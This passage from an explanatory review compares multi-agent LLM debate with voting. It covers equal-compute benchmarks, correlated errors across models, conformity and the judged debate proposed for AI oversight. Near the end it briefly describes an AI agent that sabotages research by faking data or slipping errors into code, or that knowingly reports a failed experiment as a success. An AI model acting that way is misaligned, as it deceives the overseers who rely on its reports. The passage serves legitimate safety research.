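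(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6

In a single debate, an agent's belief in the correct answer rises to 7/10 if four agents answer correctly and falls to 5/10 if only two do. But the total is always 10 after the first round, so the rises and falls cancel out on average. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale whenever the average belief of the agents it reads equals its own.

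Each agent is therefore still right 60% of the time on average, while a vote on the first answers is right 68% of the time. That comparison is slightly unfair, because a peer debate usually ends in a vote too. In this example, a vote after one round of debate would be right about 67% of the time. This is slightly worse than the first vote because all the agents have read the same five answers, so one unlucky set pulls them all in the wrong direction.

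Voting can also fail, because it favors the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. If each agent had only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote among five would be right 32% of the time.

In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy before voting stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. This could be because the agents only counted answers, but they might also have weighed one another's reasons and been persuaded by bad ones about as often as by good ones.

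The theory assumes that agents don't weigh reasons. In the mouse example, the agent that objects to the starting sizes counts as one "no" against two "yes" answers, no matter how good its point is. The model also gives every answer equal weight and leaves out anything an agent might gain from thinking again.

For debate to beat a vote, something has to bias the agents' updates towards the correct answer. Choi and colleagues showed this by making agents keep any correct answer they reached, which requires an answer key. Qwen's average rose to 82.9% after five rounds. They then tried two versions that replaced the key with the majority answer. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both averaged about 76.3% after two rounds, compared with 73.3% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for a plain vote.

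### Starting with more answers and weighing them by confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same theory but changes two of its conditions. First, it makes the starting answers more varied by asking for ten and beginning the debate with the set of five with the most distinct answers. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for a Qwen model and from 74% to 90% for a Llama model.

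Choosing the most varied answers to start a debate can remove a correct majority. Suppose six of the ten answers are correct and the other four are wrong in different ways. The most varied set of five contains the correct answer only once, so a vote would be a tie and the agents would have to recognise the correct answer from the reasoning behind it. Zhu and colleagues prove that a varied start helps, but only by assuming that more distinct answers never make a debate less likely to succeed. In ordinary debates, they found only a very weak correlation between the variety of the first answers and the gain from debating (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

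Their other change is to have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10. Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained the agents by rewarding correct answers and confidence that matched whether the answer was right. The training also taught the agents to consider one another's confidence.

Suppose the belief is again (3, 2), and three agents answer correctly with a confidence of 8 while two answer wrongly with a confidence of 4. With weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the correct answer gains 2.4 and the wrong one gains 0.8. Belief in the correct answer rises to 5.4/8.2, or about 66%, whereas equal weights would have left it at 60%. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the truth rises on average with this kind of weighting, as long as more confident answers are more likely to be correct. If the agents were more confident when wrong, weighting by confidence would move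 them away from the truth.

The table gives the average accuracy over their six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, five rounds | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with varied starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with varied starting answers and trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The improved debates beat the vote by a small margin, but they used more answers to do it. Five agents debating for five rounds write 25 answers, and the varied start needs extra candidates, while the vote used five answers. A vote over 25 answers might have done as well.

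The training also complicates the comparison, because the main results don't include a vote among the trained agents. Zhu and colleagues trained another set of agents to pick the best answer without using confidence. Starting from varied answers, those agents averaged 74.0% with Qwen and about 70% with Llama, so confidence seems to have added one or two percentage points.

### More agents or more rounds?

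In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding agents or debating for longer improved accuracy on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. With three agents running on Llama 3 8B, accuracy tended to fall slightly as the number of rounds before the vote went from one to ten, apart from an unexplained jump at the end. With three rounds, accuracy tended to rise slightly as the number of agents went from one to ten.

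Choi and colleagues saw a similar decline. When every Qwen agent read all the other agents' responses, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found that later rounds were mostly useless rather than harmful. In teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% on the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed about the same through the fifth round. The first exchange can expose a mistake, but after that the agents have seen most of what the others can contribute. A research system may still benefit from a later round if it runs a new experiment first.

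Less contact between agents can also help. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that agents often only polished the first agent's answer. When every agent had to draft its own answer first, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average. In another version, the agents saw one another's latest solutions but couldn't discuss them, and accuracy rose from 58.3% to 65.7%. Telling agents to be more critical gave no reliable improvement, so a Contrarian's instructions may not be enough by themselves, though that result comes from a small model answering yes-or-no questions.

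Kaesberg and colleagues also compared voting after a discussion with continuing the discussion until enough agents agreed. They report that voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks, but much of that average comes from a set of murder mysteries, where voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. The small model had trouble following the consensus instructions. A 70-billion-parameter model followed them, and the large gap disappeared.

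### Giving the vote the same budget

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, voting beat debate with fewer model calls. When debate wins, the comparison is fair only if the vote had at least as much compute. Agents in a debate also read what the others wrote, which takes compute, so counting their answers isn't enough to check this.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent answers a system could buy with the tokens from one debate. For K agents and T rounds, in which each agent reads only the other agents' latest messages, the number is

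k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term covers each agent's answers in all rounds, and the second covers reading the other agents' messages. If prompts and answers are equally long, r is 0.5. Three agents debating for three rounds then use as many tokens as 9 + 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 15 independent answers. If the agents reread the whole transcript every round, token use grows faster.

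Ferreira and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, with 23 open models from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Three agents debated for three rounds, and the vote used nine independent answers from the same model.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
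| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on three of the four tasks. Debate and voting differed by more than chance would explain only on common-sense questions, where voting did better. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents kept rereading one another's answers.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical problem that had made debate look worse. Long transcripts could exceed what a model was able to take in, without any visible error. With this fixed, debate tied with the vote instead of trailing it by 1.8 points. Other studies may have underestimated debate for the same reason if nobody checked for it.

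The researchers expected teams of different models to do better, since different models should make different mistakes. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. But a vote can also combine different models, and across 80 teams of three models, debate averaged 88.4% while a vote of nine answers from the same models averaged 89.4%.

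Several smaller comparisons point the same way:

- *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate with voting at six context-window sizes. Debate's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below the vote to 0.7 above, and every difference was within the margin of error. Both methods did better than one agent writing a single long chain of reasoning.
- *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out.
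- *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) had agents revise their own answers without reading anyone else's. On a set of hard academic questions, this beat debate with all three models tested and used less than half the tokens.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) is a weaker test of argument than its title suggests. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and multi-agent systems equal budgets of thinking tokens, but the prompts told debaters to reason in private and output only an answer, so a critic couldn't see the reasoning behind the opponent's answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the multi-agent systems in this study scored only 0.7 percentage points lower on average.

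He also re-examined the results of nine studies, including this one and Choi and colleagues'. Some of the systems in them used designs other than debate. In 123 cases, a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a vote or similar method. In 53 of those cases, the system did not beat the vote or similar method. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than methods that sampled several answers or had a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures can't show how often debate fails in general.

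In his own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated hard multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They got 56.7% right using an average of 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote of 16 independent answers got about 58% right using 13,982. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that debate is more than 3.5 points better than voting.

### Debating whether an answer contains a mistake

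The strongest results for debate at equal compute come from a task closer to checking research. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked agents whether a response by GPT-4 contained a mistake. GPT-4's tasks were writing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question was answerable.

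Chen and colleagues chose this task because different models tend to miss different mistakes. A judge that always picked the right side when two models disagreed would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task.

Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of debate between two different models. One of the models also acted as the judge when the method needed one. In the first kind, the agents defended opposite verdicts and tried to win. In the second, they tried to reach a consensus. In the third, which Chen and colleagues designed, the agents tried to help the judge find the truth. They could concede good points, had to look for weaknesses in their own claims, and supported their arguments with quotations that the system checked word for word. The system held this third kind of debate only when the two models' first verdicts differed.

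The table shows average results for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. F2 is like F1 but gives more weight to recall, so missing a mistake lowers the score more than raising a false alarm.

| Method | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 74.9 | 82.2 |
| Vote | 74.3 | 81.5 |
| Debate to win | 60.1 | 56.4 |
| Debate to reach consensus | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| Collaborative debate | 76.3 | 86.3 |

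Chen and colleagues increased the number of answers from both models until the vote used 28 calls, but its F2 levelled off at about 82, still below that of collaborative debate. Debate also did better than repeated answers from either model alone, with the same number of tokens. This suggests that the two models contributed different knowledge, which more answers from one model couldn't replace.

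Collaborative debate beat GPT-4o mini alone by 4.1 points on F2, but by only 1.4 on F1. An agent that flags every response will never miss a mistake, so it can get a high F2 score without being useful. If 60% of responses contained mistakes, that agent would score 88 on F2.

Collaborative debate was still a real improvement over the vote on the answerability task. Judging by the scores, it found about 90% of the mistakes, compared with about 75% for the vote. With both methods, roughly 65% of the responses flagged as mistaken really were.

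The partner also has to be good enough for debate to help. Over ten repeated runs, GPT-4o mini had an average F2 of 81.0 alone and 79.4 when it debated with Mistral Small, a weaker model. For pairs of similar strength, debate scored two to three points higher than the better agent alone.

The same method made little difference on maths. With two small models and 16 calls, collaborative debate scored 90.6% on grade-school problems, compared with 90.8% for repeated answers from one of the models. On a much harder set of competition problems, it scored 20.0% compared with 13.3%, but if the set has the usual 30 problems, the difference is only two problems.

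As with the errors in data tables, one agent can quote an unmet requirement that another overlooked, and the other can then reread it. A second opinion on a common-sense question may contain nothing to check.

### Would stronger models change the result?

These equal-compute comparisons mostly used models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and none described here tested debate on one of 2026's leading models. Ferreira and colleagues chose smaller models because the strongest ones answer almost every question on the usual benchmarks correctly, which leaves debate little room to improve the results. Strong models can still fail at many research tasks, but those tasks rarely have an answer key.

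Zhou and colleagues ran the closest comparison that uses a recent model. They tested six GLM-5.2 reviewers against one, but the two sides didn't have equal compute.

A second model of debate, from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, helps explain why stronger models could go either way. Let a be the chance that an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one during a round, and b the chance that an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one. If a share p of agents is right before the round, the expected change in that share is

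(1 − p)a − pb

A round of debate increases the share of agents who are right, p, only if p is below a/(a + b), where a is the fraction of wrong agents who correct themselves and b is the fraction of right agents who change to a wrong answer. If a is 30% and b is 10%, the threshold is 0.3/0.4 = 75%. A group that starts with 60% of its agents right rises to 66% after one round, while a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%.

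A stronger model starts with more right answers, so a debate can turn more of them wrong. But it may also be better at telling good arguments from bad ones, which would raise a, lower b and raise the threshold. If agents with right answers never changed them, debate could only help. The formula treats a and b as fixed, though they may depend on how many other agents already agree.

The evidence from small models fits the first half of this. Zhu and colleagues found that debate tended to help more on datasets that were difficult for the model. Kaesberg and colleagues found that discussion among Llama 3 70B agents rarely did better than one agent reasoning step by step. Alone, that model did much better than the 8-billion-parameter version. Neither result shows how well a current frontier model resists a bad argument about a research question.

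Even below the threshold, debate has to beat both the agents' starting accuracy and the vote. In the example above, a round of debate raises each agent's accuracy from 60% to 66%, while five independent agents at 60% reach 68% by voting.

### Hypotheses can't be counted like answers

A system can use a vote for research decisions that have only a few possible outcomes. For example, in a Co-Scientist match, the Ranking agent could run its single-turn comparison several times, in both orders, and take the majority. Several agents could also vote on whether a result supports a hypothesis. The benchmark results suggest trying a vote before using debate.

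But a vote returns only a verdict. In the mouse example, that verdict would be yes, and the system would have no record of one agent's concern about starting tumour size. A debate that reached the same wrong verdict could still have recorded the objection, and the system could then rerun the analysis. The question-answering benchmarks don't measure this benefit, so they may underestimate the value of debate for interpreting results.

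Voting may not work when agents propose hypotheses, because five agents can easily write five different ones and the vote would be tied. Choi and colleagues suggest that their theory could extend to free-form text by treating answers with similar meanings as agreement, but choosing hypotheses this way would still favour the least original ones.

Choi and colleagues also tried debate on one free-form task, summarising news articles, and compared the best agent's scores at each stage. One measure of overlap with a reference summary rose from 27.6 before debate to 28.3 after three rounds, while another fell from 18.7 to 18.5. These changes are little evidence of improvement, and matching a reference summary is a very different goal from finding a new hypothesis.

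For free-form output, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing debate with a method in which several agents write independent drafts and one further call chooses from or combines them. Both methods should use the same total number of tokens. AutoResearchClaw's ablation did not include this comparison. It would require the same model to write extra hypotheses without critical roles, and the synthesiser would then work from those.

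Debate should have a better chance of beating a vote when the agents have read different things. If they all see the same evidence, their messages can't add information about the answer, although discussion may help them use that evidence. An agent that has read papers the others haven't can tell them something new, which is what the battery and InsightAgents systems are designed to allow.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five agents choose among four candidates. Every agent saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Another six criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of those.

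| Method | Correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of five agents with partial evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30 answers with partial evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate with partial evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate beat voting by a wide margin, because adding votes only repeated the mistake that the shared criteria encouraged. But the agents often failed to pass on what they knew. Every agent mentioned both of its private criteria in only 6% of questions. In another run, the debaters received messages about unrelated questions instead of one another's arguments, and they answered 24.8% of questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

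These agents ran on a small model, and agents running on a stronger one would probably share more of their evidence. Still, the single agent used roughly a thirtieth of the tokens and scored about five times as high as the debate. If all the relevant papers fit into one agent's context, a research system should try giving them to that agent before dividing them among debaters.

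## Why do debating agents settle on the same wrong answer?

Three agents debating whether drug X worked can reach a unanimous but wrong yes in two ways. They may all miss that the treated mice started with smaller tumours, so none of them raises it. Or one agent may notice the difference but drop its objection after reading two confident replies that the drug worked.

Debating agents can settle on the same wrong answer because of correlated errors, where several agents make mistakes on the same items. They can also do so through conformity, where an agent gives up its answer because the others disagree, even though they haven't shown that it is wrong. Researchers often connect conformity with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to.

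By saving each agent's first answer, a developer can tell whether a team lost a right answer during the debate or never had one. In one experiment from *The Cost of Consensus*, teams of ten agents running on Ministral 3 8B, a small model, ended 238 debates about hard arithmetic problems with the wrong answer. In about half of those debates, at least one agent had the right answer before the exchange began. No agent did in the rest, so protecting the agents from peer pressure would not have been enough.

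### Missing the same flaw

Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose the reviewers have some of the same blind spots. Half the time they act as one reviewer, so either all of them catch the flaw or all of them miss it. The other half of the time they are independent. The chance that all three miss it is then

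0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.1635

or about 16%. That is six times as high, although each reviewer is exactly as good as before.

The correlation between any two reviewers' errors in this example is 0.5, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ among n reviewers into an effective number of independent ones:

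n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For three reviewers with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 3/2 = 1.5. The formula describes how much independent information the panel provides, not how accurate its majority will be.

On one test, recent models from different companies tended to make errors on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The three judges therefore provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single judge. Because the models made so few errors, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68.

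Weaker models made less similar errors, with a correlation of 0.20 among five small open-weight models judging the same pairs. Two larger studies from 2025 had already found that better models make more similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. They took only the questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often the models chose the same wrong option.

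| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

This measure is especially relevant to debate because agents with the same wrong answer seem to confirm each other, whereas different wrong answers would at least give them a disagreement to discuss.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did so, even after accounting for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Debating agents that use models from different companies can therefore still make the same mistakes.

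Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions, so a high overlap can be misleading. The basic correction is

k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

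If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k would be 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

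Most of the effect doesn't seem to come from questions being hard for every model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the small models found each pair, the correlation among the leading models barely changed.

Adding more judges doesn't stop models from agreeing on a wrong answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges should all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were equivalent to only about two independent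 votes on similar tasks.

Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Whether an experiment is flawed usually depends less on interpretation, so these figures may not carry over to research.

In Litvak's test with psychology papers, the best reviewing system missed some of the planted errors. Other systems caught most of these, but no system caught the remaining few. Pooling the findings of different systems can therefore catch many errors that a single system would miss.

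### Giving up the right answer

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied what happens when agents start with different answers. They ran debates among three agents, using GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in various combinations. The agents answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, read one another's reasoning, and revised their answers over two rounds. Wynn and colleagues repeated this five times and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after the debate. The table shows five of the ten teams.

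| Team | Common sense | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

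Across all ten teams and three tasks, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons, including every one on common-sense questions. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The team with two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on every task, even though Llama, the stronger model, had the majority.

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers. Agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and this continued in the second round. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it.

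Counts like these can make agents look more easily misled than they are, because a group that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose, as in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model. If 80 of 100 agents are right and every agent has a 10% chance of switching, eight will go from right to wrong and only two from wrong to right. The counts therefore don't show that peer pressure caused the switches. Some agents might have changed their answers if just asked to think again.

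### Two controls for peer pressure

*The Cost of Consensus* compares debate with two alternatives that help explain why debating agents settle on the same wrong answer. In each, ten copies of a small model answer a question, revise their answers twice, and vote.

In the debate, each agent sees its own previous answer and those of the other nine, with their reasoning. In isolated self-correction, each agent gets the same kind of revision prompt but sees only its own previous answer. Both conditions let agents reconsider, so the difference in results is the effect of reading other agents' messages.

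But those messages also make the prompt much longer, which could disrupt a small model whatever the messages contain. The noise control tests for this by having agents read other agents' reasoning about unrelated questions. If agents do worse in debate than in the noise control, the extra text alone can't explain it, and something about reading relevant answers must be hurting their performance.

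| Model and task | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic questions | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, academic questions | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic questions | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B, arithmetic | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |

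The academic questions come from MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Qwen lost 1.7 points on these questions when it read irrelevant reasoning, and 4.3 more when the reasoning was relevant. Most of the loss therefore came from what the other agents wrote about the question.

By contrast, irrelevant text lowered Ministral's arithmetic score by 17 points, and relevant text lowered it by a further 10.6, so distraction seems to have done more damage than persuasion. In the debates, an agent with a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time. A developer who saw only the debate score might try to make the agents less likely to change their answers, but shorter messages could help more.

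The noise is somewhat useful to the agents because it contains sound reasoning about other problems. Qwen did better on arithmetic with the noise than alone, perhaps because it picked up useful methods.

*The Cost of Consensus* also reports switching as rates, which avoids the problem with raw counts. On the academic questions, Qwen agents with a right answer switched to a wrong one 12.9% of the time, and those with a wrong answer switched to the right one 18.9% of the time. About 57% of the agents' first answers were right, so of every 100 agents, about seven would lose a right answer and eight would gain one. The Qwen agents therefore weren't especially prone to replace right answers with wrong ones, and debate did worse because isolated agents improved more.

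Debate made the agents agree more but answer correctly less often. On average, 87.2% of Qwen agents gave the most common answer before the first exchange. That share rose to 90.1% after the debate, but fell to 81.7% when the agents instead revised alone. A research system that stops when agreement grows would have accepted the less accurate result with more confidence.

The agents' stated confidence didn't help them decide whom to believe. After debating, Qwen agents with the right answer were only 1.4 points more confident on a 100-point scale than those with a wrong one, compared with 4.2 points after self-correction. Their average confidence was about 95, even though only about 60% of the answers were right.

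The six-point gap between debate and self-correction is uncertain. It comes from 100 questions that the researchers ran three times. When they repeated the experiment at a higher temperature, which makes a model's answers more varied, debate scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the change came from self-correction doing worse. The safer conclusion is that reading other agents' answers gave these small models no reliable benefit, while debate used about three times as many tokens for Qwen.

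Neither control separates the effect of the other agents' arguments from the effect of their number. An agent that reads nine messages saying "B" may switch because their reasoning persuades it or only because it is outnumbered. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates the two by having agents reconsider after seeing no peer messages, only the others' answers, or both their answers and their reasoning. The distinction matters for a research system because a developer could hide how many agents chose each answer but would still want the agents to read each other's arguments.

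### Agreeing without being persuaded

*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models as they switched to a unanimous group's answer on questions that required an intermediate fact. Agents that switched still represented the fact behind their original answer, even when the researchers hid that answer from them. Strengthening that representation restored the original answer in two Qwen models but not in a Gemma model.

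If the same thing happens in research debates, a unanimous verdict could hide a concern that one agent still has the information to raise. In the mouse example, an agent that had worked out the problem with the starting sizes might vote yes and not mention the problem in its final message. The system would do better to keep that agent's first message than to rely on its last one.

### Does telling an agent to be skeptical help?

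Role panels may reduce conformity, since an agent told to object has less reason to give in, but telling a model to "be the skeptic" doesn't give it any new knowledge. If it can't recognise that unequal tuning explains a result, it may write in a more critical tone and object to the sample size instead.

*The Cost of Consensus* argues that giving identical models different prompts mostly changes their style without making their errors more independent, but it calls this argument speculative. Work by Hossain and colleagues offers some indirect support. In their main panel, five models each judged pairs of responses twice, once by choosing directly and once by rating both responses first. On one dataset, judges that used different methods had errors just as correlated as judges that used the same method. These methods were scoring formats rather than roles, so a carefully written role might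 make errors more independent.

A scripted critic can also cause harm if it has to find something wrong with everything. The invented numbers below illustrate the trade-off when 20 of 100 conclusions are flawed.

| Reviewer | Real flaws caught | Objections to sound conclusions | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewer | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 64% |
| Reviewer told to be harsh | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 31% |

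The harsh reviewer catches four more flaws and raises 32 more false objections. If the synthesiser can check each objection, for example by rerunning the code, the false ones may only waste compute. If it can't, it may drop sound conclusions or fill the paper with unnecessary warnings. RoundtableReview's quota of objections carries this risk.

A dissenting agent can still help when it is right. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites work by Kumarappan and Mujoo, who found that a single correct dissenter sharply reduced how often other agents gave in. This suggests that a developer should tell the critic what evidence to look for instead of just telling it to be critical. For example, the Methodologist could be told to search the code for images that appear in both the training and test sets.

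### Using different models

Mixing models should reduce correlated errors, but it can also introduce a weaker agent that misleads the others. Both effects appear in the experiments.

*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that teams of different models sometimes beat the best team made of copies of one model, but usually scored between the best and worst single-model teams. If a developer already knows which model is best for a task, using copies of it will often be just as good. If not, a mixed team can avoid relying entirely on the worst model.

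Mixing model families may be more useful as protection against a bad participant. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), one agent tried to mislead the group, and mixed panels did better than single-family panels in every setting tested. Research agents rarely try to mislead each other, but one that has misread a file and defends its mistake could have a similar effect.

Choosing models by individual accuracy doesn't necessarily give the best panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* improved panels by replacing some of the six most accurate models with models ranked 15th to 32nd, because the top models largely duplicated one another.

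Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, with mixed results. The effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. On the RewardBench pairs, the vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models had a smaller advantage, the large mixed panel did best, with 71.3%.

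In a debate, unlike a vote, a weak model can explain something the others missed, but it can also spread its mistakes, as the Mistral agent may have done in Wynn and colleagues' experiments.

Debate can narrow the range of ideas even in mixed teams. This matters more for proposing hypotheses than for checking results. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared debate with voting among different models on creative tasks. In one comparison, debate raised the quality score from 79.2 to 85.6 but lowered the diversity score from 3.41 to 3.29, so separate sessions produced more similar work. A modified debate that also gave each agent a different "cognitive lens" raised diversity to 3.91, with a quality score of 84.3. Role prompts may therefore help agents produce different ideas, even if the prompts don't help them spot errors.

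Some research systems already combine different models. CMIP-Forge used Claude and GPT to review climate analyses, although its reported cases don't show what the second model contributed. The tests with planted errors are better evidence that using different models helps in research, but those tests pooled the reviewers' findings without having the reviewers debate.

### Protecting the first answer

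A simple defence against conformity is to have every agent commit to an answer before it sees the others' answers. Kaesberg and colleagues found that this can also raise accuracy. The developer can also use these first answers to see how much the agents agreed before they could influence one another.

An agent should keep its own first answer in view. *Silent Dissent* reports that hiding this answer raised the rate at which one small Qwen model gave in from 8% to 89%. A research system could easily hide it by accident if it summarises or cuts the transcript to save space and leaves out an agent's original objection.

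RoundtableReview and VerifyAgent both work with research material and have their agents write independently at first. Their experiments don't separate the effect of that step from the rest of the design. A simple ablation would be to run the same reviewers on papers with planted errors, with and without independent first comments, and count how many correct comments remain at the end.

Hiding the agents' first answers does not correct an error that they all share. If none of the three reviewers notices the starting sizes of the tumours, all three will still make the same mistake.

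### Rewarding agents for being right

Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their total. The idea came from studies in which people gave less partisan answers to factual questions when they could earn money for accuracy. The promised payoff didn't reduce the number of agents that abandoned correct answers, and in many cases increased it.

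The agents received no actual reward, so this tested only the effect of a prompt. Training can change a model's behaviour more directly. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a mixed team of small models averaged 52.4% after debating without the special training, and the best team that included trained agents reached 56.9%. However, the best team had also swapped its two smallest agents for a larger model, which could account for some of the difference. A team that kept both models and trained all its agents gained 5.0 points from debating and improved on all four benchmarks.

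Neither experiment specifically rewarded justified dissent. To do so in research, a developer would need to know which objections were justified, because rewarding every objection would train agents to raise false ones. The developer could use papers with planted errors, where the correct objections are known in advance. An agent would gain reward for standing by a correct objection when the group doubted it, and lose reward for insisting on a false one. It might still learn to recognise planted errors better than natural ones, so the developer would need to test it on mistakes that human researchers had made.

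## When does the wrong side win a debate before a judge?

Judged debate doesn't need the two sides to agree, so it avoids much of the pressure to conform that affects peer debate. It relies on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the mouse example, the side that says drug X worked has to defend an account that fits all 60 mice, while the other side only has to find one thing that doesn't fit and show it to the judge.

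This advantage matters most when nobody can check an agent's work directly. A research agent might misread a file, or it might knowingly report a failed experiment as a success. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that sabotages research by faking data or slipping errors into its code. In each case, the user would depend on a second agent to expose the problem.

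Even if it is hard for an agent to argue for something it knows is false, a mistaken agent doesn't face that difficulty. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that a debater convinced of a wrong answer may defend it just as well as its opponent defends the right one.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

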